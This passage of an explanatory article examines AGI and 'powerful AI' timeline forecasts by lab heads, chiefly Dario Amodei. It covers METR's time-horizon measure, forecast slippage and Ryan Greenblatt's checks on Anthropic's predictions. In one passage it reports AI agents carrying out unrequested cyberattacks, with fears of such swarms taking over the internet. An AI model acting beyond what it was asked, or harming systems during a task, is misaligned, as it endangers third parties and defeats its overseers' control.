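# What AI Lab Heads Said in 2025 About When AGI Would Arrive, and How Their Dates Have Fared

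## What the lab heads were dating, and why 2025 looked like a slowdown

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across all or most cognitive work. In 2025, the heads of the handful of companies trying to build it said publicly roughly when they thought it would arrive. The best known, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, all talked of it as years away rather than decades. Yet by the autumn many commentators had decided that progress had stalled, largely because of OpenAI's release of its GPT-5 model in August. Judging who was right requires more than checking the dates, because the lab heads were often predicting different events and had very different levels of confidence in the years they named.

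### AGI, powerful AI and superintelligence

The physicist Mark Gubrud was among the first to use the term AGI. In a 1997 article he described machines that could stand in for human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. The meaning has since changed, as Goldman (2025) recounts in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*. In the early 2000s the researchers Shane Legg, Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss popularised the term for a system that could learn to do any cognitive task a competent human can do. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than the earlier definition because the system has to outperform people rather than match them, but looser because it has to do so only at most work, and only at work somebody would pay for. According to a report relayed by The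 Decoder, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its main backer, tied AGI to returns of around $100 billion for early investors.

These differences can determine whether a system such as GPT-5 counts as AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as its standard and divides human cognition into ten abilities, following the tests that psychologists give to people. Each ability counts for 10 percent, and a total of 100 percent is AGI. GPT-5 scored 57 percent, against 27 percent for its 2023 predecessor GPT-4. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, because it could not keep learning from its experience. By this standard, GPT-5 is not AGI, and neither is any other model without lasting memory, since such a model can score at most 90 percent.

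Whether GPT-5 counts as AGI depends on the definition. If AGI means outperforming a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, there is a strong case that it does. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined more broadly which published families of definition would support the claim that the generative systems of 2024 and 2025 were already AGI. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim, but those based on a battery of human abilities, or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, did not. Economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. The scoring was one person's judgement, so the exact tally should not carry much weight, but the wording of the definitions is enough to show that they disagree.

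Amodei dislikes the term AGI and uses "powerful AI" instead. By this he means AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and works alone for days or weeks. This standard requires more ability than a well-educated adult has, though only in most fields. People still disagree about whether a model could meet it without human-like memory. Hendrycks and colleagues think the usual workaround, giving the model a very long record of everything so far, fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

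People often picture superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, as the next milestone after AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several other milestones that could come before or after AGI. One is AI that carries out all of AI research and development without human input, which is close to the "automated AI researcher" for which OpenAI gave dates in October 2025. Another is AI that does almost every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. If a company stops giving dates for one of these milestones and starts giving them for another, the new dates are for a different event and are not simply a revision of the old forecast.

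### From the reasoning models to GPT-5

Confidence was high in early 2025 because OpenAI had just brought out o1 and o3, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI trained them heavily on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and they could suddenly do things that earlier models had failed at badly. In a January 2026 podcast essay, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and follows AI closely, attributed the excitement to the hope that skill learned on checkable problems would carry over to messier work, where answers are hard to check.

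The lab heads accordingly sounded more optimistic. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, Hassabis said AGI was "probably a handful of years away", and Amodei was "relatively confident" that models would be better than people at almost everything within two or three years. Altman also told Donald Trump, shortly before the inauguration, that the industry would deliver AGI during the new administration. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* reported all this in February and complained that "in just a few years" is a comfortable forecast, near enough to excite people and far enough away for them to forget the promise before it falls due. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published a few months later, describes AI taking over AI research in 2027 and then rapidly improving itself.

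Many people expected GPT-5, released in early August 2025, to be as big a leap as GPT-4, which Microsoft researchers had said in 2023 showed "sparks" of AGI. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year. With progress that fast, models by August might have succeeded half the time at programming tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. GPT-5 achieved that success rate on tasks that take a little over two hours.

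The public reaction had less to do with such figures. Users complained that GPT-5 was cold and curt compared with GPT-4o, its predecessor, and some wrote as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. At a dinner with reporters, Altman conceded that the company had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout", as Roytburg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*. He also said that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, and that OpenAI had better models it lacked the computing capacity to offer. His remark about investors fit the view that AI progress had stalled, but his claim about better models, if true, weakened that view, because it meant GPT-5 was not the best model OpenAI could build.

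Goldman's article followed on August 25. She wrote that GPT-5 had "landed with a thud", with incremental improvements where many had expected a breakthrough. She also cited two people who had recently been more enthusiastic about AGI. Altman had called it "not a super-useful term", and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI a few months after he predicted AGI within three to five years. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, both called AGI overhyped.

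A lab head can stop using the term "AGI" without changing his forecast, so these remarks don't establish that progress had slowed. The term had become awkward for OpenAI because of its agreement with Microsoft. If OpenAI's nonprofit board declared that the company had achieved AGI, the agreement would restrict Microsoft's access to later technology, and Microsoft was reportedly pushing to remove that clause. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told Goldman that Altman was blurring the term to keep regulators away while OpenAI carried on building.

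The claim that AI progress had stalled soon spread well beyond people who had ever held a view on when AGI would arrive. 80,000 Hours found journalists and academics saying that GPT-5 was a massive failure, that AI was more or less useless, and that the companies might be close to bankruptcy. Forecasters who followed the field had changed their minds too, but by much less. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted arrival of AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 over about a year. The measurements available at the time did not show a stall. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that summer that autonomous capabilities "may have recently advanced even faster than the long-term trend". By February 2026, after more model releases, the sense of urgency had returned, and 80,000 Hours had to add an update to an essay only weeks old.

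### Time horizon

METR's evidence rests on a measure called the time horizon, which is used in nearly every serious argument about AGI dates. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled human would take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, using 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

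The researchers then paid experienced professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For a minority of tasks they had to rely on estimates. AI models attempted the same tasks about eight times each. For every model the researchers fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the length of the task:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

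Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. The horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and about 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Across all the models, it doubled roughly every seven months.

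The hours in a two-hour horizon measure the difficulty of the task, not how long a model works unattended. Models usually finish much faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can replace someone for two hours of an ordinary working day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its human times resemble those of a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project, and that its tasks are tidier than most real work. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizons shrank by a factor of four to six when they required 80 percent success instead of 50.

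GPT-5, which disappointed people in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. That was a little under two doublings short of the eight hours on the very fast path Greenblatt had thought possible. He put the doubling time during 2025 at around 135 days, which left GPT-5 some eight months short of that path. The field was still moving faster than its long-run average, a doubling about every 210 days.

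The measure has weaknesses that matter more as models improve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the data and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) acknowledged that results were growing more sensitive to analysis choices as fewer tasks remained that were hard for the models, and by May 2026 the evaluators were warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The trend has proved more robust than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, whereas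 a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly while getting harder to measure.

### Held, moved or changed meaning

We can track an AGI forecast long before we know whether it was right. The date has held if the lab head still gives it for the same event, and it has moved if the lab head now gives a different date for that event. It has changed meaning if the new date is for a different event, whether or not the lab head acknowledges the change. These categories don't measure accuracy, because a lab head can keep repeating a date that turns out to be wrong.

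It takes some reading to tell whether two forecasts refer to the same event, though a few lab heads make it easy. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei repeated the definition of powerful AI that he had published in 2024, so his earlier and later dates can be compared. The comparison is harder when a lab head mentions AGI one year and "superintelligence" the next. Sometimes an observer first has to operationalise the forecast, which means restating it precisely enough that people who disagree about AI can agree on whether it came true.

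For dates that moved, slippage measures how many years the forecast date moves for each year that passes. Suppose a hypothetical chief executive says in January 2025 that AGI will arrive in January 2028, and a year later says July 2028. Her date has moved half a year in one year, so the slippage is 0.5. AGI has gone from three years away to two and a half, and if she kept revising at that rate, it would arrive in January 2031, six years after her first forecast instead of three. A slippage of 0 means the date held. At 1, the event always stays equally far away, which is what Axios accused the industry of. Above 1, the event gets further away, as with the Metaculus forecast, which slipped by about 2.3 during 2025. Negative slippage means the date moved earlier. Slippage can't be computed when the event itself has changed, such as from AGI to an automated researcher, because the difference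 between the two dates doesn't measure a change in either forecast.

The wording around a date matters as much as the event being dated. "AGI could arrive by 2027" commits the speaker to very little. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten can say it honestly, and won't have been wrong if 2027 passes without AGI. "We expect AGI by 2027" is a stronger claim, but it could mean either that AGI is more likely than not by then or only that 2027 is the most likely single year. Because most people's forecasts have a long tail of late dates, the most likely year can come well before the year by which AGI is more likely than not. "50 percent by 2027" removes the ambiguity. It also means the speaker thinks AGI is just as likely to come later or never, so its failure to arrive by then would count against the forecast without refuting it.

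Aguilera Briones cites expert survey results that show how misleading a year can be without its probability and a definition of the milestone. The experts gave a 10 percent chance by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047, that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same thing, they did not give a 50 percent chance until 2116. A headline could report any of those three years as the date the experts gave. The date in *AI 2027* was misleading in a similar way. According to 80,000 Hours, its writers expected a superhuman coder a year and a half later than one appears in their story.

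Two forecasts can give the same years with different levels of confidence. In January 2025, Amodei spoke of the next two or three years, meaning 2027 or 2028. A year later, as Fortune (2026) reported, he argued that powerful AI may come in as little as one to two years, which again means 2027 or 2028. But he called himself relatively confident in the first forecast and said only what may happen in the second, a difference that wouldn't show on a chart of the years alone.

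## Anthropic: powerful AI by early 2027, and 90 percent of code by September 2025

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is known for predicting powerful AI by early 2027, largely because of one sentence in a March 2025 blog post. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, named similar years before and after that post, but usually with less confidence, and the company hedged more in the letter to the White House that the post announced. That same month, Amodei forecast how much code AI would be writing by September 2025. This was a much smaller claim, but its deadline was only about six months away, and his later comments on it give some indication of how he treats his own forecasts.

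### From "could" to "will"

Amodei described his idea of powerful AI in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, writing that it "could come as early as 2026". He also warned that it could take "much longer", which The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* interpreted as an admission that he had no clear timeline. He gave only an earliest date, which is consistent with either a 5 percent or a 50 percent chance of powerful AI arriving in 2026.

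Three months later, Amodei made a bolder prediction. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a strong model that it had trained cheaply, and he wrote an essay urging the United States to keep restricting China's access to AI chips. In a passage that appears in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, he argued that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". He may have meant that the chance was above one half, or only that these were the two most likely years, in which case it could be as low as a third.

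In interviews the same month, he said he was "relatively confident" that models would beat people at almost everything within two or three years, which means by January 2028 at the latest. It seems fair to read "relatively confident" as a probability of around 70 percent. In his February statement on the Paris AI summit, he said that powerful AI, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", would arrive possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly no later than 2030.

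In March the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy was collecting advice for a national AI plan. Anthropic (2025) wrote in its submission that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which is again an earliest date. On the first page, however, the company wrote without hedging that "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration." The administration ends on 20 January 2029.

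Anthropic then wrote in a blog post, "We expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and gave *Machines of Loving Grace* as the source. "Could" had become "will", and the window now closed in early 2027 instead of at the end of that year, but Amodei's essay supports neither change.

Rough arithmetic gives an idea of how far apart the letter and the post were. Suppose the company was nearly certain of powerful AI by 20 January 2029, gave almost no chance to any date before October 2026, and spread its probability evenly over the 28 months in between. The six months from October 2026 to March 2027 then get a little over 20 percent, and the fifteen months from October 2026 to the end of 2027 get slightly more than half. But "we expect" implies a probability of more than half for those first six months alone. On these assumptions, the odds in the post were more than double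 those in the letter, and people remembered the post's version.

The company also set a slightly lower bar in the letter and the post than Amodei did. His definition, which he repeated word for word in January 2026, requires AI that is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" in most relevant fields. It also requires that the computers used for training be able to run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. The company asked only for AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners, and left the copies and the speed out of its list of properties. So in 2027 people could reasonably disagree about whether a system qualifies if it matches a laureate but costs too much to run in the millions.

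### Even odds on 2028

Anthropic kept its forecast after the disappointment over GPT-5. Co-founder Jack Clark said in September 2025 that he still thought it was on track.

Amodei first softened his forecast in January 2026, when he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" but could also be "considerably further out". He presented this as a restatement of his 2024 essay, but strictly it wasn't one. The 2024 essay had said powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and the earliest date he now allowed was January 2027, at most a year later. When an interviewer at Davos asked him that month whether he stood by 2026 or 2027, he said he didn't think it would turn out to be far off.

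He gave probabilities a few weeks later to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel's video editors get better over months as they learn his taste and audience. Patel asked in what year he would be as happy with an AI as with a human editor, if each had six months' experience of working for him. Amodei replied that the country of geniuses would be able to do this. His hunch was that it would take one to two years, "maybe more like one to three", and he called the hunch "more like a 50/50 thing".

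Amodei was far more confident about a ten-year timeline, which he gave a 90 percent chance in one answer and 95 or 99 percent in another. About half of his remaining doubt came from the possibility of outside disruption, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which the chip factories were destroyed. The other half concerned work whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery on the scale of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He told Patel that skills learned on checkable tasks already transferred substantially to this work, and that he was "almost certain" there was a reliable path.

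These figures don't fit very well with Amodei's earlier statements. Since he thought powerful AI would almost certainly arrive by 2030, he should have put the chance of its arriving by 2036 above 90 percent. But he was arguing at that point with an imagined sceptic who expected human-like AI in 2035, and later in the conversation he said he had "very high conviction" that it would come within a few years. These were spoken answers, and it would be a mistake to treat them as points on a single worked-out probability distribution.

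Amodei also said in the interview that there was a good chance Anthropic or another company would build a model within a year or two that keeps learning on the job, which GPT-5 could not do. He thought powerful AI might not need this ability. He pointed out that a model can already read a million words of context at once, which would take a person days or weeks.

Patel doubted that Amodei was acting on his beliefs, because Anthropic was buying less computing power than some of its competitors even though Amodei thought a country of geniuses could be a year or two away. Amodei answered that he was less sure about the revenue than about the technology. Data centres take a year or two to build, so he had to decide in early 2026 how much capacity to have at the end of 2027. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. Two more years at that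 rate would bring it to $1 trillion, but if he bought computing power to match and revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, the company would go bankrupt. He added that trillions in revenue could take one, two or conceivably five years to arrive after powerful AI exists. This seems a good answer, but it also means we can learn little from Anthropic's purchases about how confident Amodei is in his date.

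### How far the date has slipped

We can compare these forecasts by the date by which each speaker thought powerful AI more likely than not. If we take that to be the latest date in each of the earlier forecasts, Amodei's "two or three years" of January 2025 gives January 2028, and the blog post gives about March 2027. His February 2026 hunch of even odds within two years gives February 2028, or February 2029 if we allow him three years.

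| Earlier forecast | Latest date then | Latest date in February 2026 | Months moved | Months elapsed | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025 | January 2028 | February 2028 | 1 | 13 | 0.1 |
| Amodei, January 2025 | January 2028 | February 2029 | 13 | 13 | 1.0 |
| Anthropic's post, March 2025 | March 2027 | February 2028 | 11 | 11 | 1.0 |
| Anthropic's post, March 2025 | March 2027 | February 2029 | 23 | 11 | 2.1 |

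So Amodei's own date had barely moved if we take his shorter range, while the company's had slipped by at least a year for each year that passed. The table's two rows for January 2025 probably understate how far his date moved. He was "relatively confident" then and at even odds a year later, so his even-odds date in January 2025 must have been earlier than January 2028.

Neither Amodei nor Patel described any of this as a revision. When Patel read out the forecast of late 2026 or early 2027 as Anthropic's prediction, Amodei did not correct him. Amodei recalled having written in 2024 that powerful AI would come "in 2026, maybe 2027", and added that he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two. What he wrote in 2024 was much less firm than he recalled.

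Amodei's critics make the broader charge that he has been saying "two to three years" since 2023. Axios had made the same complaint about the whole industry. If the charge is right, his slippage is 1 (his predicted date moves back a year for every year that passes) over a longer period than the table covers, and there is no reason to expect that to change in the next two or three years.

But in 2023 Amodei was describing a weaker system. Patel also interviewed him that year and asked what to expect in three years. Amodei predicted a system that, over an hour's conversation, would be hard to tell apart from a generally well-educated person. He did not require it to do Nobel-level science, work alone for weeks or run laboratory equipment. In 2026 Patel told him that he had been right. The later forecasts are of a different event, so we can't measure any slippage between 2023 and 2025. One of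 the "two to three years" forecasts cited in the charge also came true.

Patel still felt let down by it. He had assumed that a machine able to pass for an educated person for an hour would also be able to automate large parts of white-collar work, and it couldn't. Sceptics can fairly object that Amodei's 2023 forecast was accurate about the system, but people could learn much less from it about the consequences than they thought. The same problem is less likely with powerful AI, because the definition includes doing a capable employee's work unsupervised for days or weeks. Amodei also offered a blunter test, saying that if the country of geniuses existed, "everyone in Washington would know it".

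Summarizing his own record, he said the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is reasonable for a look back over a decade of progress, but very wide for a forecast made only two years ahead.

### Ninety percent of the code

In a March 2025 interview, Amodei described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", or between June and September. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially ..." of it. People often drop the "may" when they repeat this. He also said that programmers would still have to decide what the software was for and how to design it.

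He didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant all professional programming, the forecast was clearly wrong. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, took the more charitable view that it was about Anthropic when he checked it in October 2025, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*

By then Amodei had twice suggested that the forecast had come true. In September he said that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude", and complained that people thought the forecast had failed because Anthropic hadn't fired 90 percent of its engineers. But if the share was 70 percent, the forecast had failed regardless of how many engineers Anthropic kept. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether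 he meant 90 percent of all the code at Anthropic. "On many teams", Amodei replied, "not uniformly". Journalists reported that he had called the prediction "absolutely true", but mostly left out this qualification.

Greenblatt concluded that the forecast was probably false. He considered merged code, which engineers add to a shared codebase that colleagues use or the company might deploy. By this count, a minority of teams had reached about 90 percent, but he thought the figure for the whole company was more like 50. Including all useful code, even scripts run once and thrown away, would bring the figure closer to 90 than to 50, but few people would take Amodei to have meant that. One employee had claimed at a conference that the share was 90 percent, which Greenblatt thought was wrong. He based his estimate on Amodei's public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees, not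 on a measurement. Anthropic could have settled the matter by publishing a figure and explaining how it counted.

Greenblatt also tried to estimate how bad a miss this was. "Three to six months" suggests a middle estimate of four and a half months, and perhaps a 65 percent chance that it would happen within six. Greenblatt expected it to take 9 to 15 months, or until between December 2025 and June 2026. He reckoned that if he had written down his own forecast in March, he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit. A forecaster gains one bit on a rival by giving twice the probability to what happens. On the six-month question alone, Amodei had in effect given a miss a 35 percent chance, so a rival would have needed to give it about 70 percent to gain one bit. That is a modest margin, as plenty of good forecasters lose by that much on a single question.

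Greenblatt objected more to how Amodei made the claim than to the miss. He thought Amodei had an incentive to make progress look fast, and that people should put little trust in his off-the-cuff statements unless an official document backed them up. He trusted precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models, because more mechanisms prevent falsehoods there. Greenblatt gave the 2027 date itself only about a 6 percent chance. He thought Anthropic ought to revise it during 2026, and worried that the company would be slow to admit an error there too. Amodei did lower his confidence in early 2026, but he didn't acknowledge the change, so the worry was only partly borne out.

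The share probably reached 90 percent within a few months of Greenblatt's check. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 26 January that AI was doing 90 percent of the programming behind Anthropic's products, including its own models. In February Amodei told Patel that the forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. If Greenblatt was right about October, the company reached 90 percent between then and late January, one to four months after Amodei's deadline and around the early end of Greenblatt's range. But neither Axios nor Amodei explained how they were counting, and if they included the throwaway scripts, Anthropic may have reached 90 percent earlier. Amodei also understated how long ago he had made the prediction, which makes it look closer to on time than it was. He told Patel it was "eight or nine months ago", but it was eleven.

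The twelve-month deadline in the second part of the forecast passed in March 2026. In February, Amodei still listed 100 percent of the code as a separate milestone from 90 percent, though he said some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code themselves.

### What the share of lines leaves out

By 2026 Amodei was calling 90 percent of lines "a very weak criterion". He gave Patel a series of harder ones: all of the lines, then 90 percent of a software engineer's work from start to finish, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos, then all of that work, and finally a 90 percent fall in demand for engineers. He expected AI to complete end-to-end coding in one or two years. Patel pointed out that the first milestone might mean little, since compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions, have written all of the final code for decades and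 nobody regards programmers as 100 percent automated.

Part of the trouble is that typing code is only part of the job. Amodei mentioned Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering by which the part of a process that you haven't sped up limits how fast the whole can go. If code-writing takes a fraction c of an engineer's time, and AI removes a fraction a of that work at no cost in time, the engineer works faster by a factor of

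1 / (1 − c × a)

An engineer who spends 30 percent of the week writing code would work about 1.37 times as fast if AI did 90 percent of it, and only 1.43 times as fast if AI did all of it. Amodei thinks the step from 90 to 100 percent makes a big difference to productivity. He could be right, but it would have to be because a model that needs no help can carry on without anyone waiting for it, since writing the last 10 percent of the code saves so little time.

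AI also increases the amount of code, because generating it takes so little effort that people produce things they wouldn't have written by hand, such as a web page for viewing the results of one experiment. All of this raises AI's share of the lines while adding little value. For this reason Greenblatt guessed, in the post for Redwood Research, that engineers at a company where AI writes 90 percent of the code would probably be less than twice as productive. A reader objected that they should be at least four times as productive, arguing that engineers are responsible for the code they commit, so the AI-written code must be worth having unless Anthropic's standards had collapsed. That is a fair point about quality, but good code can still have little value, and the objection doesn't account for the time engineers spend on other work.

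Amodei gave a still lower number in February 2026, when he put the total speed-up from coding models at 15 to 20 percent, up from perhaps 5 percent six months earlier. If that means doing the same work in less time, the models were saving Anthropic 13 to 17 percent of its time while writing, by his account, at least 90 percent of its code. The share of code that models write can therefore be much larger than the speed-up they provide. Amodei was probably talking about the company's overall progress and not the output of individual engineers, so his figure doesn't quite settle the argument between Greenblatt and his reader.

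Patel wasn't convinced that even this much was real. He cited a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers felt that AI had made them more productive, when it had made them about 20 percent less productive. Amodei answered that the gain within Anthropic was "really unambiguous", because a company under so much commercial pressure has no time to fool itself. This is a weak answer, since the programmers in the trial were sure of themselves too. Patel also asked why the company with the best coding model didn't pull away from the others. Amodei said that a gain of 5 percent had been too small to notice and that the effect was only now starting to matter. He expected the gain to keep growing gradually, to 25 percent and then 40, in what he called a "soft takeoff".

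### Faster progress and a deliberate delay

By September he no longer described it as gradual. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, and he feared that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He wanted the whole industry to slow down. In an interview broadcast that month, he called the exponential rate of progress a "warning sign", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. CBS News titled one clip with his admission that he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress, although in February he had told Patel that it was going about as he expected.

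He didn't give a new date for powerful AI in making this case. The closest he came was writing that slowing down might give "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability". So in September he thought those levels were still ahead, but near enough for a year or two to matter. His comments on medicine offer another small clue. In 2024, The Decoder reported, he expected major medical advances within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI's arrival. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". Taken literally, the two statements together imply that powerful AI would arrive around September 2026. But he hedged both with "could", so the similarity is weak evidence.

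Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it then had to describe the acceleration to investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three successive versions of its prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold.

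It requires AI to be improving at twice the baseline rate, and the automation of research to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the increase. The policy allows the company to "observe or expect" the doubling. Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. As Zinner points out, it didn't say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Days earlier, METR, which had seen more of the internal evidence than the public had, reported that the company's August risk report understated the acceleration.

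A doubling in the speed of progress would move the end of Amodei's two-year range from February 2028 to around the end of June 2027. About fifteen months remained when Anthropic filed on 10 November, and at twice the speed, fifteen months of progress would take seven and a half months. This crude calculation is probably too generous, because Amodei had already allowed for some acceleration in February and because Anthropic only expected the doubling. Even so, the resulting date is a few months after the window in the blog post.

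Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, is more direct evidence. Under the company's policy, a model can also reach the same threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Powerful AI ought to come close to that, since it would have Nobel-level ability in computer science and be able to work alone for weeks. Anthropic wrote in the card that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close. Mythos 5.2 was its newest released model, so this doesn't rule out a stronger one inside Anthropic or at another company. But Greenblatt said he would trust this kind of document, and by this account Anthropic's best public model was not powerful AI when the window opened.

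Three weeks later, the company delayed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January", according to a passage from Amodei's second essay on the subject, quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text and other data. Amodei said the company would use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. He denied that any particular incident had prompted the decision, Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that the industry should "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

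A model whose pretraining begins in January 2027 is unlikely to be ready by March. For powerful AI to appear within the blog post's window, it will probably have to come from a model that Anthropic had already pretrained by November, or from another company. Another company's model would count equally, since Anthropic never said it would build powerful AI itself. The delay also complicates the scoring, because Amodei has some control over when powerful AI arrives, and since September he has been trying to make it later. If it arrives in the spring of 2027, a few weeks after the window closes, the delay would be a fair excuse. The delay can't account for an arrival in 2028 unless the rest of the industry slows down as well.

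## A safety researcher's test of Anthropic's 2027 date

If powerful AI doesn't appear by early 2027, we will learn little from that alone. In a November 2025 post for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control, Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of its arriving by then at about 6 percent. He took Anthropic to mean roughly 50 percent, because its people had written "we expect" in one place and "could" in others. Greenblatt therefore gave failure not quite twice the probability that Anthropic did, so a failure would favor his forecast by a little under one bit of evidence, while an arrival on time would favor Anthropic's by about three bits. He also didn't want to wait until the middle of 2027 to find out, because people would need to change their plans if powerful AI were about to arrive. So he worked out what should happen in 2026 if Anthropic was right.

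### What would count

Amodei's phrase "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" is hard to score, so Greenblatt defined powerful AI by three kinds of work it should be able to take over. It should be able to do virtually all AI research and development, advancing the field without human help at least about as fast as people would. In most scientific fields, it should be able to take over nearly all the research that people can do remotely at any given company or laboratory. It should also be able to do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Greenblatt didn't require it to do all of this at once, because there might not be enough computing power. But Amodei had described millions of fast copies, and Greenblatt inferred that these could cover perhaps a quarter or more of America's remote office work.

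Greenblatt considered a weaker claim that Amodei might have meant, that powerful AI could replace any one employee of a large organisation but not all of them, because it would lack their variety of minds. Even a Nobel laureate can't run a drug company alone. Greenblatt rejected this reading because it doesn't fit a "country of geniuses". That seems right, though someone could still use it to defend the forecast in 2027.

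Greenblatt took "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year, then charitably extended it to the first half. He wrote that the forecast would clearly have failed if, at the start of July 2027, AIs obviously couldn't do any of the three kinds of work. He relied mainly on AI research, because companies will try to automate it as soon as they can and their own employees could easily tell if they had succeeded. Office work would take longer to judge, because an AI has to learn the particulars of each job. Under his rule, some outcomes would be neither a clear failure nor a success, such as an AI that had automated AI research by July but was still poor at biology.

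### Working backwards from March 2027

Apart from Amodei's forecast about code, Greenblatt knew of nothing Anthropic had predicted for 2026. He therefore built a timeline on its behalf, assuming fairly smooth progress rather than one enormous breakthrough, and borrowed the pacing from *AI 2027*. In that scenario AI reaches roughly his standard for powerful AI in September 2027, about halfway between a superhuman AI researcher and an AI that can do any remote job. He needed it to happen in March. He also judged that AI in October 2025 was about four months behind the scenario, where the scenario had put it in June. The 27 months from June 2025 to September 2027 had to fit into the 17 months from October 2025 to March 2027:

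17 / 27 ≈ 0.6

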